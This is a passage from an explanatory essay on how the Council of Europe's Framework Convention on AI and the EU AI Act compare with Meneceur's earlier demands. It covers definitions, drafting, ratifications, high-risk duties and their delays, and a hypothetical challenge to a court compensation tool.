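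A lawyer advising an applicant rejected by software would first have to ask whether the software was an AI system under the future EU regulation. With a broad definition, almost any algorithmic tool would need a conformity check before sale. If the definition covered only recent techniques such as machine learning, an applicant rejected by an older kind of program would lose that protection, even if the bias was the same. The signatories did not choose between the two definitions. They complained that the term "artificial intelligence" made it hard to choose sensibly, because decades of marketing had attached fantasies to it.

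They preferred "algorithmic decision-support system", a term that France's human rights commission had encouraged in April 2022. To show the difference, they asked whether anyone would let a delicate court case rest solely on "mathematical or statistical processing". They argued that people swing between excitement and alarm when the same thing is called artificial intelligence, and that a plainer name would make it obvious that humans had designed the system and were responsible for it. They also thought it would give the law a lasting definition. This is the best reply in Meneceur's signed work to the objection that law ages quickly.

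Their model was the legal term "land motor vehicle", which covers cars, lorries and motorcycles, so lawmakers don't have to debate the hovering vehicles of *Star Wars* or the flying cars of *Blade Runner*.

The comparison makes the proposal look easier than it is. An inspector can usually see whether something has wheels and an engine, although electric bicycles are hard to classify. Software is harder, because even a keyword filter or a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by exam marks supports a decision. The new term would help Khadija, since it would cover the recruiters' software whether or not it learned from data. But lawmakers would still have to decide how much influence on a decision is enough. The term is also too narrow in one respect, because a model that writes a legal brief or produces a fake photograph does not obviously support anyone's decision, and chatbots were already in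 wide use when the article appeared.

New York City had tried something similar with a task force on "automated decision systems", but its members still could not agree on what the term covered, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The think tank shared the French signatories' worry that "AI" suggests superhuman machines, when policymakers are often dealing with narrow and fallible algorithms. It also described a separate choice about how broad a definition should be, which lawmakers would have to make whatever term they used.

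The AI Act and the Framework Convention both kept the term "artificial intelligence", but some of the disputes about their scope had little to do with it. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. The negotiators were arguing about who should have obligations, and a different term would not have settled that. Marra (2025), in *Rischi algoritmici*, points out that even for the court tools that the AI Act classes as high-risk, someone must identify the risks before anyone can assess them, and that this is neither simple nor automatic.

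The Act also classes recruitment software like the kind that rejected Khadija as high-risk. But in May 2026, ActuIA's *Ethics, Trust & Regulation* reported that Europe was delaying the high-risk duties for such tools until December 2027. Until then, an applicant in her position has to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law.

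## How the adopted laws compare with his plea

### From CAHAI to the treaty

The Council of Europe finished its AI treaty nearly five years after creating its first committee on AI. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up that committee, CAHAI, in September 2019. CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 found gaps in the protection existing law gave, and favoured combining binding and non-binding instruments. CAHAI's final proposals, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates to December 2021, set out the elements of a general treaty that more specialised texts could later supplement.

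Like Meneceur, PACE, the Council's assembly of national parliamentarians, wanted a treaty. It backed CAHAI's work and urged the ministers to draw up a binding instrument that would cover the whole life of an AI system, address everyone involved and include ways to put the rules into effect.

Meneceur's jobs at the Council of Europe put him close to CAHAI, but this does not mean he wrote its proposals. Clementina Barbaro, his fellow guest at the Strasbourg bookshop in 2020, is the co-secretary on record. His 2023 chapter on the Council's work follows CAHAI from its launch to the creation of its successor, according to the table of contents from Bruylant (2023). The chapter also covers how the Council regulated earlier technologies, including some unrelated to computers.

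The successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began work in 2022 and finished the draft in March 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights*, the CAI had to write an instrument based on the Council's human rights standards that was also "conducive to innovation". CAIDP notes that governments kept civil society organisations out of the drafting group. This is awkward for Meneceur's argument, because he objected to companies writing their own rules, and much of this treaty consists of rules that governments wrote for themselves in private. Governments do answer to voters, though, and most need their parliament's approval to ratify.

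### What the Framework Convention requires

The final treaty, the *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), requires each state party to adopt or maintain measures that keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because existing measures can suffice, a government that considers its current law adequate can ratify the treaty without passing anything new.

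These duties are strictest for public authorities and for private firms acting on their behalf, so a contractor that runs software for a court is fully covered. For other companies, a state only has to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

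Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, includes three of the declarations, and they already differ. Norway undertook to apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not name any. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act. If Norway and Ukraine both ratify, a job applicant rejected by a company's software could therefore expect more from the treaty in Norway than in Ukraine.

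The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic processes. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could affect people's rights. These exclusions hardly affect the courts, but they matter more for surveillance, where the government claiming the exemption will often also decide what its security requires.

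The article on remedies comes closest to what Meneceur wanted. When a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that someone documents how it works and how an authority or company uses it. The people affected must be able to get enough of this information to contest a decision that rests largely on the system. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. But the article ties these remedies to the state's existing international obligations and its own legal system. It therefore adds less in countries that already protect people well, and may be hard to enforce in countries that don't.

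States must also have measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and listening to the people whose rights are at stake. In 2020 Meneceur thought a moratorium on AI in the justice system was reasonable. The treaty requires each government to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that government.

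Each state must appoint at least one independent supervisory body with enough expertise and money to do the job. These bodies could become the "commissioners for algorithms" that Meneceur suggested in 2018, if governments pay for them. States must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help states settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine anyone, and the treaty has no court of its own. A state can leave by giving a little over three months' notice.

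### Critics and ratifications

Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor disappointed with Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* reported in March 2024 that the Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, was disappointed with the draft. It thought the provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently. The following month, PACE approved the draft unanimously but regretted the imbalance between the public and private sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The regret is understandable, since the assembly had asked for a treaty that addressed everyone involved.

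Defenders of the treaty reply that a flexible text lets countries with very different legal systems join. When it opened for signature in September 2024, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. Her claim has some support, since the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed although none belongs to the Council of Europe. The United States would probably not have signed a text that put the same duties on its technology companies as on its public authorities.

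But a signature commits a country to very little, and none of those five had ratified by late November 2026. So far, the concession on private companies has led to signatures but no binding obligations outside Europe.

The 21 signatories are 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the five outside countries and the EU. No EU country has signed in its own name. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the treaty (Conseil de l'Union européenne, *Proposition de décision du Conseil*, 2025). Two committees of the European Parliament found the treaty compatible with the AI Act (Szczepanski, *Council of Europe AI Convention*, 2026). The full Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May.

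According to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the treaty next, on 28 October. The Council of Europe had listed no further ratification by 26 November. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states. The EU does not count as a member state, so the treaty still needs three more, including at least two from member states. Even if all three came in December 2026, the waiting period would delay its entry into force until 1 April 2027.

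Moldova, Canada and Israel told a committee meeting in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Projet de rapport de réunion* (2026). The committee, which took over from the CAI, is developing HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also plans guidelines for public bodies that buy such systems, and a court could use these guidelines. In 2018 Meneceur expected soft law to prepare the way for binding law, but here the binding text came first, and much of the practical detail is being left to soft law.

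The EU also wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its member states, according to EUR-Lex. If all the current signatories ratified and the other 20 had one vote each, the EU could outvote those 20 combined. They can refuse to give the EU 27 votes, because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. If they accept, the EU's reading of the treaty, which relies heavily on the AI Act, could have a lot of influence.

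### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is law throughout the EU, but some of its main duties do not apply yet. Its method comes from product safety law. Suppliers check a system before they sell it, and the requirements rise with the risk.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a few uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. COMPAS would probably fall outside the last ban because it also uses the person's criminal record. In a European court it would more likely count as high-risk, so the supplier could sell it after meeting the Act's requirements.

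The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and similar tools for settling disputes out of court. Software for administrative work, such as anonymising rulings, is not on the list. Narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and tools that detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement are also exempt, if the system does not profile people. A court could probably use the exception for detecting patterns to check whether divorce awards differ by place of residence, as Meneceur once suggested. The supplier initially decides whether an exception applies and must document its reasons.

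Suppliers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data, keep technical records, build in logs and human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A court must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. But the EU is postponing these duties. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament had scheduled a vote on the changes for 25 March 2026, before negotiations with the member states. In May, ActuIA reported a delay until December 2027 for recruitment software. The delay also covers court tools, which are on the same list of high-risk systems. The original Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already used.

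The Commission had proposed the delay largely because technical standards were late. So the timetable of a binding law passed by parliamentarians and ministers still depended partly on the industry-dominated standards groups that Ho-Dac had described.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Since August 2025 their makers have had to document them and respect copyright, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order its maker to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Framework Convention has nothing comparable. These powers could make a model safer for everyone who uses it, but they would not let a litigant find out whether her judge had relied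 on it.

### Measured against his demands

Meneceur has continued to speak on the subject of his 2021 article. Lamy Liaisons' *Forum des Éclaireurs du droit 2025* (2025) lists him as a speaker on how to strengthen trust in AI in legal practice. But he appears to have published no overall verdict on the final text of either law, so the table compares his earlier demands with the two laws as they will work once they fully apply.

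| What Meneceur asked for | Framework Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Binds states, but has no court or fines | Binds suppliers and users, with fines |
| Statute and courts decide what error rate is fair | States promote reliability; no error rate | "Appropriate" accuracy; no error rate |
| Published error rates and open training data | Enough information to contest a decision | Accuracy figures for the court using the tool; no general duty to open the training data |
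| Outside audits | Independent national supervision | Regulators can inspect, but suppliers of court tools carry out their own checks before sale |
| Judges free to depart from the tool | States protect judicial independence | The person overseeing the tool can disregard its output |
| A moratorium in the justice system | Governments consider whether some uses need one | No moratorium; a few uses banned |

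The AI Act gives Meneceur most of what he wanted on legal force, but much less on who decides what counts as a fair error rate. It requires suppliers to look for bias in their data, but does not specify which of the two ideas of fairness in the COMPAS dispute applies. Suppliers will still make that choice unless a standard, a regulator or a court makes it for them.

Neither law includes his proposed rule that judges and lawyers should not be liable merely for departing from an AI system's suggestion, so national law would have to add it.

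### Contesting a compensation tool

Suppose a pianist injures her hand in a road accident and asks a French court for €70,000. The court's software, trained on past awards, suggests €42,000, and the judge awards €43,000. The judgment gives reasons but does not mention the software, and the pianist wants to know whether it influenced the sum.

If the Framework Convention were in force, it would apply even though France has not signed it separately, because agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states. The court is a public authority, so the weaker rules for private companies would not apply, even if a company had built the tool. The state would have to make sure that the pianist could get enough information to contest an award based largely on the tool.

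The word "largely" creates a difficulty, because the judge can reply that €42,000 was one figure among several and that the reasons in the judgment are the real ones. The small gap between the suggestion and the award may mean that the judge relied on the software, but a tool that predicts judges well would also produce a small gap. It would help to know whether the judge saw the suggestion before settling on a sum, and how often judges at that court depart from the software.

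The pianist will have more protection once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Putting a figure on the injury is a central part of the judge's task, so the supplier should fail if it argues that the tool only does preparatory work. The supplier would have to design the tool so that judges stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Meneceur warned of the same tendency when he discussed DataJust. The court would have to tell the pianist that it had used the tool, and she could then ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role and of the main elements of the decision.

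She might learn that the tool had treated her job as ordinary office work. She could then argue on appeal that the judge had not properly considered how the injury would affect a pianist. The system's logs might also show when the judge consulted it, although the Act gives her no express right to see them. Neither law would overturn the judgment or increase the award. An appeal court would have to do that under ordinary French procedure. Regulators could not intervene, because the Act bars them from interfering with judges' decisions.

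In December 2026 the pianist's position is much weaker. The treaty is not in force and the high-risk duties are still about a year away. Her right to an explanation depends on the tool's high-risk status, so she will probably have to wait for that too. She can still appeal and invoke her right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as such a decision if its recipient draws strongly on it. To use that argument, she would need evidence of how the judge used the €42,000 figure, and she may not know that the tool exists.
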